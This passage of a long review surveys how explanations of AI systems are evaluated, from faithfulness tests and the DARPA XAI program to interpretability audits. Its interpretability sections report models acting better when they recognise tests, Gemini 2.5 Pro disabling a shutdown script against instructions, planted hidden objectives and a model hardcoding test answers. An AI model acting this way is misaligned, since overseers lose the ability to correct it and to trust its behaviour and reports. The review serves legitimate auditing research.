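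The evidence across many such cases was mixed. When three models chose among four options, adding the missing fact changed their choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference wasn't statistically significant for three other models, or for the first three when they had six options. In about 32% of cases where a model named a specific fact as missing, the profile already contained it.

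These tests measure different things because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, although some researchers try to reverse-engineer it from the network's internals. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" for this reason. Each test also has weaknesses. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a language model may still call a review positive after a researcher has deleted every word that expresses an opinion. The model's explanation may have been false, or the model may be guessing from the remaining words.

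### True about the model but misleading about the world

Suppose that a test of faithfulness worked perfectly. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an explanation could pass it and still lead people to false conclusions. A simplified version of their example has a model with two inputs. The first is the signal that the model should recover plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone:

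*x₁ = signal + noise*
*x₂ = noise*

The noise has nothing to do with the signal, so *x₂* by itself says nothing about the outcome. The best model subtracts the second input from the first, which removes the noise completely. With a signal of 1 and noise of 2:

*x₁ = 1 + 2 = 3*
*x₂ = 2*
*output = x₁ − x₂ = 3 − 2 = 1*

One simple form of feature attribution multiplies each input by its weight in the model. This gives +3 for *x₁* and −2 for *x₂*, so *x₂* looks important. A common faithfulness check would confirm this, because replacing *x₂* with zero changes the output from 1 to 3, which is wrong.

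Whether the attribution is misleading depends on the question it is supposed to answer.

| Question | Answer | Is it right to call *x₂* important? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer delete *x₂* from the model? | No, the output would change from 1 to 3 | Yes |
| Does *x₂* alone help a scientist predict the outcome? | No, it is only noise | No |
| If the noise rose from 2 to 5, would the output change? | No, it would be 6 − 5 = 1 | No |

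The first question is about what the model does with its inputs, and the second is about the world. The third is also about the model, but concerns what happens when the noise changes at its source and affects both inputs.

Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure changes with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees that age is important to the model may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor for the disease. Similarly, the weight a hiring model gives to an applicant's sex doesn't alone show whether the model is discriminating or removing the influence of sex from another input.

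According to Haufe and colleagues, many popular methods, including LIME, common versions of Shapley values and counterfactual explanations, assign importance to inputs like *x₂*. Models that people can read in full have the same problem. A reader can see that the formula *x₁ − x₂* uses *x₂*, but can't tell why without knowing how the two inputs are related in the data.

Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a formal requirement that a method mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Pattern, one method that meets this requirement here, relates the model's output to each input separately. The output doesn't vary with the noise, so *x₂* gets a score of zero. That score is right for the scientist, but a developer who deleted *x₂* because of it would ruin the model.

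A formal standard therefore needs a stated purpose too, and Haufe and colleagues accept this. Their proposed process begins by finding out what users and other stakeholders need to know, and they expect several "use-case-dependent" definitions of a correct explanation. This starting point is much the same as Doshi-Velez and Kim's, but Haufe and colleagues differ on how to check the result. They want researchers to use mathematical analysis and artificial data for which the correct explanation is known. They consider human judgement insufficient on its own, since an expert may reject a correct explanation that shows a pattern nobody has noticed before.

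### When a task exposes a false explanation

Defenders of user tests can reply that most of these failures come from badly chosen tasks. An explanation can't fail a test that only measures people's trust in the system. But if people have to predict what the model will do after someone deletes the shaded words, those who believe a random heatmap will often be wrong. Mayne and colleagues base their score on this idea. Jacovi and Goldberg also mention forward simulation as a way to measure how well an explanation matches a model. They object only when researchers infer faithfulness from how well people do their own job.

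This reply works only if the test includes cases in which the falsehood makes a difference. A student who learned the most misleading bail rules would predict the model's output correctly for about 98% of defendants, so the rules would look excellent on a random sample. To expose them, a test needs defendants whose race or gender leads the model to a different output than the rules give. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore the model with a tool that could show, for example, how it treated defendants of different races, only one of the six trusted the model.

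In an example from Mayne and colleagues, the language model GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Any number of tests with men in the car's path might have supported the stated principle.

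Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of their method depends on which related cases researchers choose. They mostly use real records that differ in one or two features, so the cases are realistic. But if two facts nearly always occur together, few real records will separate them, and someone has to suspect a particular falsehood and construct cases that would reveal it. For example, most of the patients with collapsed lungs in that test set had a chest drain. For most of those patients, a radiologist who believed the classifier looked at the edge of the lung would have made the same predictions as one who knew about the drain.

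This is a good reason to check an explanation against the model before testing it on users, but it doesn't settle how faithful the explanation has to be. Jacovi and Goldberg think complete faithfulness is probably unattainable, because every explanation simplifies and will be wrong for some inputs. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to say for which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews, for example, but not for answering questions.

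Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", but this seems too strict for one use they describe, in which a language model lists the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check each point against the patient's records, so it matters little whether the same points determined the model's own answer. An auditor who wants to know why the model gave that answer can't use the list this way.

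## The same dispute among researchers who study the inside of neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers study a network's weights and its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. For instance, they might look for the parts of a language model that complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A set of parts that carries out such a computation is a *circuit*. According to *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the field aims to understand the computational mechanisms behind what networks can do.

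The user of these explanations is usually another researcher, whose task is often to find a fault that ordinary testing has missed. Unlike a radiologist, a researcher can check an explanation by running experiments on the network. Researchers still disagree about whether to judge an explanation by how completely it describes the network or by what it helps someone do. Two essays published within days of each other in December 2025 set out the opposing positions.

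### From reverse engineering to measurable tasks

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for near-complete *reverse engineering*, a full account of how a network computes its outputs. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why they gave up this goal. Progress had been disappointing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Newer models also write long chains of thought and use tools, so there is far more to explain. These models had also begun to do things worth investigating, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

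The DeepMind team's main example is an audit of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the existing tests for misaligned behaviour, the model misbehaved 0% of the time, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this difference, called a *steering vector*, from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The vector could in principle have caused some of the misbehaviour itself. The DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely here but says researchers need to check for it.

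Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the essay, that a single pair of prompts worked better than anything from years of research on reverse engineering. Using the prompts did not require anyone to understand how the model recognised tests.

The team now starts from a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. It then chooses a *proxy task*, an easier task whose results it hopes will carry over to the goal. In this example, the proxy task would be suppressing the behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good if success at it would make researchers more confident of reaching the goal. Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but the team recommends stopping after about two weeks to look for an objective test of what they have found.

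The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and was told that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A chain of thought can be misleading, but here it only suggested a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by changing the prompt, without needing to look inside the network.

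### Sparse autoencoders against a simple formula

The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), the tool behind the descriptions in Guo and colleagues' audit of a model's training data. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers or a language model name each pattern based on the texts that trigger it. One pattern might respond to question marks and another to discussions of regulation.

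Developers train an SAE to use few patterns while keeping their sum close to the original activation. For months, the team measured its progress by how well SAEs did both. But nobody had a list of the model's true concepts to compare the patterns with, or knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried SAEs on a practical problem, detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. They compared the SAEs with a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included new *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of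 the key words in a dangerous request.

A detector built from a few nameable patterns did worse on the new prompts than the linear probe, though the team had expected it to do better because it would be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training set. The probe reached an AUC of over 0.999 on the new prompts. A detector that used only one SAE pattern could not fit the training set. One that used about 20 patterns could, but it still did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

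Part of the reason is that the SAEs lost relevant information. When the team fitted a linear probe to an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the AUC on new prompts was 0.048 lower than with the original activations. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether better SAEs would solve the problem. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few basic concepts.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the dataset. One of the patterns that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the dataset, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well.

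The DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority after these and similar results. Nanda thinks SAEs are useful for generating hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on in a model, but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The experiment with harmful requests was the second kind of case. It tested detection, and a linear probe can detect a harmful request without explaining why it classified the request that way.

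### The case for understanding the whole network

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, gives two main reasons.

The first is that some hypotheses are hard to tell apart by looking only at a model's behaviour. A model that is scheming against its developers may act just like one that isn't. Gao compares testing from the outside to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time, which takes many attempts and can mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

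The second reason is that future AI will probably look very different from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Gao thinks that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that research needs measurable results, but wants to measure faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches the network. In one test, researchers replace a network's activations with the ones that a written explanation predicts, and check whether the network still performs as well. In another, they keep a circuit, replace everything outside it with average values, and check whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. Neither test involves a user. On the strictest versions, every existing technique scores zero. Gao sees this as room for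 progress, and wants the field to reward rigour more so that researchers have a reason to attempt the harder tests.

Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, the units that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and it left out another major type of component. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models that are easier to interpret, but expects that researchers can extend the method to existing models.

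### How each side answers the other

One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding was possible, because AI models contain more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a researcher would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. If the aim is only to be more reliable than pragmatic methods, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious. The essay's best reply is that research on AI capabilities has progressed rapidly without a precise definition of its goal. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

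Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that developers will be tempted to train models against any warning sign they find. A model might then learn to hide the sign while keeping the fault. Developers who understood the cause of the fault could correct it directly.

Another objection, from 2026, is that task scores can crowd out understanding. Research on a network's internals is slow and expensive, but on a proxy task it has to compete with methods that only use prompts. Only projects that improve the score will survive, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works.

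The critics' example is the natural language autoencoder, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation closely matches the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). But nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which words, and the model may describe things that the activation doesn't contain. The tool could therefore do well on a safety task while giving a false account of the model.

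The Google DeepMind essay had already answered part of this objection. A proxy task can test understanding, for example by asking researchers to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving. The team would also welcome a complicated method that succeeded where simple ones had failed.

Other researchers object to making usefulness the aim. Bau's post *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compares the field with the glassmakers of Venice around 1600, who had turned their craft to making spectacles. Galileo used their glass to build a telescope that was useful for spotting distant ships, then pointed it at the sky even though this was not useful. A reader replied that Galileo had hoped to shed light on the great scientific questions of the time, and Bau agreed and revised the post. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks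 that too many already do.

### Searching for faults that researchers planted

Both sides value a kind of experiment called the *auditing game*. One group trains a model to have a secret goal or behaviour, and another group tries to find it. To succeed, the second group has to learn something true about the model, and the first group can check their answer because it knows the right one.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it, and three succeeded. This shows that auditors can discover a model's hidden goal, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of a tool from that of a team's skill or its access to the model. The Google DeepMind team also points out that the auditors received a dataset that included some of the documents used to implant the objective. These were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions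 amounted to a sophisticated text search. Auditors of a real model might have no such documents to find.

Researchers can't repeat a game with people who already know the answer, so later experiments used AI agents as auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used a weaker or a stronger kind of training to stop the model from disclosing it.

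The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right. It could always chat with the model. The table shows its success rate with some of the additional tools. In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote varied prompts for the auditor.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
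|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the network. Without the helper, they were no better than ordinary chat. Five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker protection against confessing. On models with the stronger protection, these tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

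SAEs gave little benefit overall but sometimes made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. With an SAE, which showed patterns related to regulation, the agent succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 with a helper that let it choose the first words of the model's replies, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model that developers train to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), this tool had also beaten other interpretability methods at extracting secrets from models.

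The agent sometimes failed to use a good clue. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. An SAE showed patterns related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have used the clue, so the low scores of such tools partly reflect this agent's limits. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may get more out of the tools.

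### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find with tools that read activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes that arose naturally. For example, when asked to explain a line of code that produces whole numbers from 2 to 11, the language model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The mistake came from the names of two parameters, "max" and "min". When the researchers changed these to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

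The team then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read such conversations and predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the studied model's behaviour. In some conditions it could also query an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two studied models and for predictor models from three companies.

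Karvonen and colleagues think these tools do better in auditing games because a planted secret often shows up in the activations as a concept that nothing in the prompt mentions. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt itself, so it doesn't stand out. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

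Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need to study weights or circuits. That would support Gao's programme. The information may also be there, and better tools could extract it. The experiment did not let the predictor change the model's activations, because that would have come close to running the test it was supposed to predict.

The team also questioned whether these tools suggest ideas that people wouldn't otherwise have. It examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behaviour, and in each case Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are not many, but a tool for generating hypotheses should suggest some that are harder to guess.

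### Whether today's tasks predict what future systems will require

Anyone who can run a model can change its prompt and see what happens, so nobody needs an interpretability tool to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues use this prediction task as a proxy for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it secretly suspected it was being tested. They argue that researchers should trust a tool less on those questions if it fails on ones whose answers they can check.

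The main disagreement is about how far such results carry over to future systems. The DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models. It also thinks they could arrive within two to five years, which makes research that produces useful results soon especially valuable. Gao expects future systems to differ more from current ones, and so puts more weight on knowledge that would still apply to them.

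One commenter on the Google DeepMind essay gave an example of a result that may not last. Choosing the first words of a model's reply works well now, perhaps because current models don't check for this trick, but more capable models may detect it. The commenter suggested training a current model to recognise the trick and then comparing the methods again, which might reverse their ranking. Someone who responded to the comment accepted tests designed for one specific change of this kind, but preferred to study behaviour that real models already show.

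Results can fail to carry over even between current models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools on models that had the same hidden behaviours and came from the same original model, and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool that does well on one type of planted fault may therefore be little help with another, let alone with a future system.

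The ambitious approach also depends on its results carrying over from small models to larger ones. Nobody has built a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, but Gao hopes that doing so would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on up to the largest models.

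## What the DARPA program set out to test, and what it reported

DARPA, the US defence research agency, made the largest attempt so far to act on the view that an explanation should be judged by its users. From May 2017 to 2021, its explainable AI program paid eleven teams to build AI systems that explain themselves and to test the explanations on people.

### Two kinds of user and eleven teams

DARPA presented the plan to possible bidders on 11 August 2016. According to the slides for that meeting, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the program was aimed at end users who need to understand the reasons for a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. DARPA expected to pay each team between $800,000 and $2 million a year, or roughly $9 million to $22 million a year for eleven teams. Every team had to include specialists in human-computer interaction as well as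 machine learning.

The program was designed for two such users. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches large collections of video, images and text, and flags a clip as showing, say, two trucks being loaded. Many flags are false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which to report and which to pursue. The other is an operator who sends autonomous machines, such as drones, on missions and uses explanations of what they did to decide which tasks to give them in future. Unlike the analyst, who can use an explanation of a single output, the operator has to predict how a machine will behave on future missions.

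*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that five teams worked on the analyst's problem, three on the operator's and three on both. One team, Raytheon BBN, had a system meant to justify in words its answers about pictures, for example that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. Another, at Rutgers, selected the training examples that would best teach a person what a model had inferred. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others on measurement. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

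Gunning and Aha insist that the effectiveness of a system's explanations "must be assessed according to how its explanations aid human users", though they grant that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, a functionally-grounded evaluation would not be enough.

### From explanation to appropriate trust

The IHMC team proposed in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) that a good and satisfying explanation gives the user a better mental model of the system, and that this better mental model leads to better performance and appropriate trust.

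Suppose the analyst's software explains that it flagged a clip because two vehicles were parked back to back. The analyst is satisfied with this explanation, finding it clear and useful. Their mental model of the software improves when they realise that it will also flag delivery vans in a crowded car park. They then discard false alarms more accurately, and come to trust the software on empty roads but not in car parks.

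Hoffman and colleagues say that this sequence holds "by hypothesis", and there are reasons to doubt every step. An explanation that looks good to a researcher may not satisfy a user with a particular job to do. Satisfied users may not understand the system, because people often overestimate how well they understand complicated things. An explanation can also reinforce a faulty mental model, for example by overwhelming people with detail or making them reluctant to ask questions.

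Better understanding may not lead to better performance either. If it reliably did, researchers could measure how well people perform and skip the difficult job of measuring their mental models. Hoffman and colleagues warn that this link is "not to be taken for granted". In one older experiment, people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. Conversely, an analyst may know that the software fails in car parks but still perform poorly because they have no time to watch those clips.

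The IHMC team's publications differ on where trust comes from. Hoffman and colleagues treat trust and performance as two results of a good mental model, while Mueller and colleagues treat trust as the result of the mental model and performance together. If Mueller and colleagues are right that people learn to trust a system by working with it successfully, a questionnaire given right after the first explanation measures trust too early.

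The team later became more critical of its model. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the published version of the 2018 report, calls the model "deficient" as an account of psychology and adds that people rarely make sense of a system in one pass through fixed stages. The paper keeps the diagram as a guide to what researchers should measure, which seems reasonable as long as they measure each stage and don't infer later stages from earlier ones.

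### How to measure each stage

Hoffman and colleagues provide a *goodness checklist* for judging the explanation itself. It has seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation is detailed enough and whether it helps someone use the tool. Researchers who did not build the system are supposed to fill it in. The checklist has no question about whether the explanation is faithful to the system, although slides by Hoffman (2019) list "veridicality or fidelity" first among the criteria in the literature. The misleading bail rules that law students trusted could have passed all seven questions.

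The *satisfaction scale* covers much the same topics, but users fill it in after working with the system. They rate statements such as "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail" from 1 to 5. The team began with nine statements and dropped one that people found confusing. The 2023 version also leaves out the statement closest to the program's aim, that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool.

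Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their evidence is modest. They asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. On an index of agreement from −1 to +1, the average was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, below the threshold of 0.50 that the team cites. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as a car's cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed the usual level of statistical significance. Eight statements rated up to 5 can give at most 40 points, so this test must have used a longer or differently scored version. The bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, which should have made them easy to distinguish from the good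 ones. The team did not test whether the satisfied volunteers had understood the explanations.

Mental models are harder to measure, and Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen methods. One is the prediction task, a form of forward simulation. They recommend also asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. Other methods have people think aloud while they work, draw a diagram of the system, or find mistakes planted in an explanation. *GANterfactual*, a study of explanations for a chest X-ray model, combined several methods. Its participants predicted the model's decisions and then described what they thought it paid attention to when it predicted pneumonia or healthy lungs. They also filled in the satisfaction scale.

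Researchers can score such descriptions by breaking them into claims. In the team's example, an expert's explanation of cruise control contains six, including that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft and that the control unit calculates the car's speed. Someone whose account includes three would score 50% for completeness. Hoffman and colleagues say that an AI system's explanation could replace the expert's. This would be risky, because a person who had memorised an unfaithful explanation would get full marks.

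The methods can also give conflicting results. In one earlier study, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. The team therefore recommends using more than one method, and suggests that 10 to 12 participants may be enough. If those participants' mental models match their performance, later studies could measure performance alone. That is a small group for such a decision, because with 12 people a correlation has to reach almost 0.6 to be statistically significant, and researchers could easily miss a moderate one.

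The *trust scale* consists of eight statements, such as "I am confident in the [tool]" and "I am wary of the [tool]". The team did not test this version but argued that it should be reliable because its statements resemble those in older scales. A more serious problem is that the score measures how much people trust a tool, not whether they should. If a tool is right 80% of the time, a user who knows this should disagree with the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and will then score lower than a colleague who wrongly believes that the tool never fails.

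IHMC's researchers recognised this distinction. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) stresses that an explanation should increase trust only where trust is justified. Testing this requires comparing people's trust or reliance with a record of when the system was right. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend measuring trust repeatedly, since one strange mistake can destroy it. The 2023 version criticises the metaphor of calibrating trust because it assumes that trust is a single quantity that settles at an ideal value, when a person may trust a system for one task and distrust it for another. This is a good objection to a single overall score, but not to checking case by case whether people followed the system when it was right.

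Other researchers have not settled on one measure of trust. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a systematic review, found that some studies measure trust with a single question, such as whether people trust a system to assess the fat content of food. Others measure how often people agree with the AI, or use separate questions about its competence, benevolence and integrity. Two studies that both report a rise in trust may therefore have measured different things.

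Performance looks simpler to measure, since researchers can count correct decisions, time how long people take, or count the practice cases people need to reach a set standard. But Hoffman and colleagues suggest that perhaps the most powerful test is how easily prospective users can be persuaded to adopt the system, and they note that many may be satisfied with shallow explanations. If adoption is the test, a persuasive explanation could score higher than an accurate one, which is what Herman had warned about.

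None of these measures has a pass mark. Hoffman and colleagues compare the problem to judging surgeons. A success rate just under 90% would be worrying for carpal tunnel surgery, while 90% would be miraculous for spinal surgery. Someone has to decide what is good enough for each use, and the team regards that decision as a matter of policy.

### Four conditions

Gunning and Aha planned experiments that would compare four conditions. In three, people would use a team's new system with full explanations, partial explanations, or none. In the fourth, they would use a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. The following example uses invented results for analysts.

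| Condition | System | Explanation | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Standard | None | 75 |
| Without explanation | New | None | 71 |
| Partial explanation | New | Highlighted image | 74 |
| Full explanation | New | Highlighted image and a sentence | 78 |

With the new system, full explanations increase the number of correct decisions by 7, from 71 to 78. The system is the same in both conditions, so the explanations must account for the gain. Full explanations lead to 4 more correct decisions than partial ones, which include the highlighting but not the sentence.

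The control condition is there because a system that is easier to explain may also be less accurate. DARPA's managers expected this trade-off and drew it as a graph, but they labelled the graph "notional" and had no data behind it. In the example, switching to the new system without explanations reduces correct decisions by 4, from 75 to 71. Adding explanations raises the number by 7, to 78, which is only 3 more than with the standard system. A team that reported only the gain of 7 would omit that more than half of it offset the weaker model.

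This design is better than a simple comparison with and without explanations, but it has gaps. It includes no placebo, such as randomly shaded words, so a gain might come from people following the system more often. It also lacks explanations written by people, the baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for. Everyone in the four conditions has an AI system, so the design can't show whether people would have done better alone.

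### What DARPA reported in 2021

In July 2021, near the end of the program, Turek's DARPA briefing *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarised the program's user studies on one slide. About 12,700 people took part. Around 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

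According to the slide, users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions without explanations. This is the least informative result, since people in the nutrition app experiment also favoured explanations that contained no information.

The program reported that explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for them to help. As worded, this is almost true by definition, and researchers can test it only if they say in advance which tasks are difficult enough. But it fits the decision-theoretic view that an explanation can't add much when people already use most of the available information.

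Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable for *edge cases*, unusual cases near the limits of what a system can handle. One would hope to see this if explanations led to appropriate reliance, but it doesn't show that they improved decisions overall. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. An explanation raises people's accuracy by 20 percentage points in those cases, but lowers it by 3 points in the other 90 because it makes them doubt correct answers. They would gain 2 correct decisions and lose 2.7.

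The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also hurt performance. An analyst with hundreds of clips to review may do better with a short, incomplete explanation, or none at all, than with a thorough one. According to the slide, measures could change over time as well, which supports the IHMC team's advice to measure trust more than once.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, let people advise a self-driving car by giving it written rules, and Turek reports that this increased trust significantly more than explanations alone did. In the same slides, he reports that the advice made the car safer, which would justify some extra trust, but he doesn't say how much.

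The summary doesn't give effect sizes for these findings or the number of studies that support or contradict each one. The most precise results in the briefing don't involve users. One team, for example, used a technique developed for explanations to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence, and raised its accuracy on bird pictures from 82.3% to 85.0%. The slide's only source for the findings about users is an evaluation report from May 2019, two years before the program ended, so it is unclear how much those findings reflect the later experiments.

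The large number of participants doesn't solve this problem, because they were spread across different experiments. Teams tested different explanations on different tasks, from driving simulators and strategy games to questions about pictures. Each team mostly filled in one or two cells of Doshi-Velez and Kim's table, those for its own method and task. If one team's explanations helped more than another's, its method may have been better, or its task may have left more room for improvement.

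DARPA had foreseen this. In 2016 Gunning asked bidders to avoid "unique, tailored problems" and planned for the evaluator to set common test problems in the second phase. Gunning's 2017 progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, still included them in the schedule. By 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems for the second phase, and no longer mentioned common ones.

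## Do explanations improve people's understanding of a system?

DARPA's 2021 summary gave no effect sizes, but several of its teams published their experiments in detail. Teams at Oregon State University, Rutgers University and the company Charles River Analytics tested whether explanations gave people a better mental model of an AI system by asking them to describe it, predict its outputs, find its flaws or work around its failures. People who did better on one of these tests didn't always do better on another.

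### Describing an agent and predicting it

The Oregon State team studied when to let a machine act on one's behalf, the question DARPA's operator faces. For the first experiment, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), the team recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map and had to attack something in one of four quadrants each turn. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. It had learned to play by *reinforcement learning*, in which it played 30,000 games and gradually became more likely to take the actions that earned more points.

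One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which the team made by altering an object in the game, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the agent's estimates changed. A third group saw *reward bars*. An agent like this normally calculates a single Q-value for each action, an estimate of the points to come. The team trained this one to estimate six kinds of points separately and add them up:

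*Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)*

Here *s* is the state of the game, *a* is an action, and each term on the right is the estimate for one kind of points. The following example uses invented numbers and only three kinds of points.

| Expected points | Attack the fort | Attack the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +40 | +15 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +70 | +30 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −20 | −5 |
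| Total | +90 | +40 |

The agent attacks the fort because 90 is more than 40. The bars also show that it accepts more damage to its allies for a better chance of destroying enemy forts. The bars are faithful in a strong sense, because the agent chooses its action by adding up exactly these numbers. The fourth group saw both the bars and the maps.

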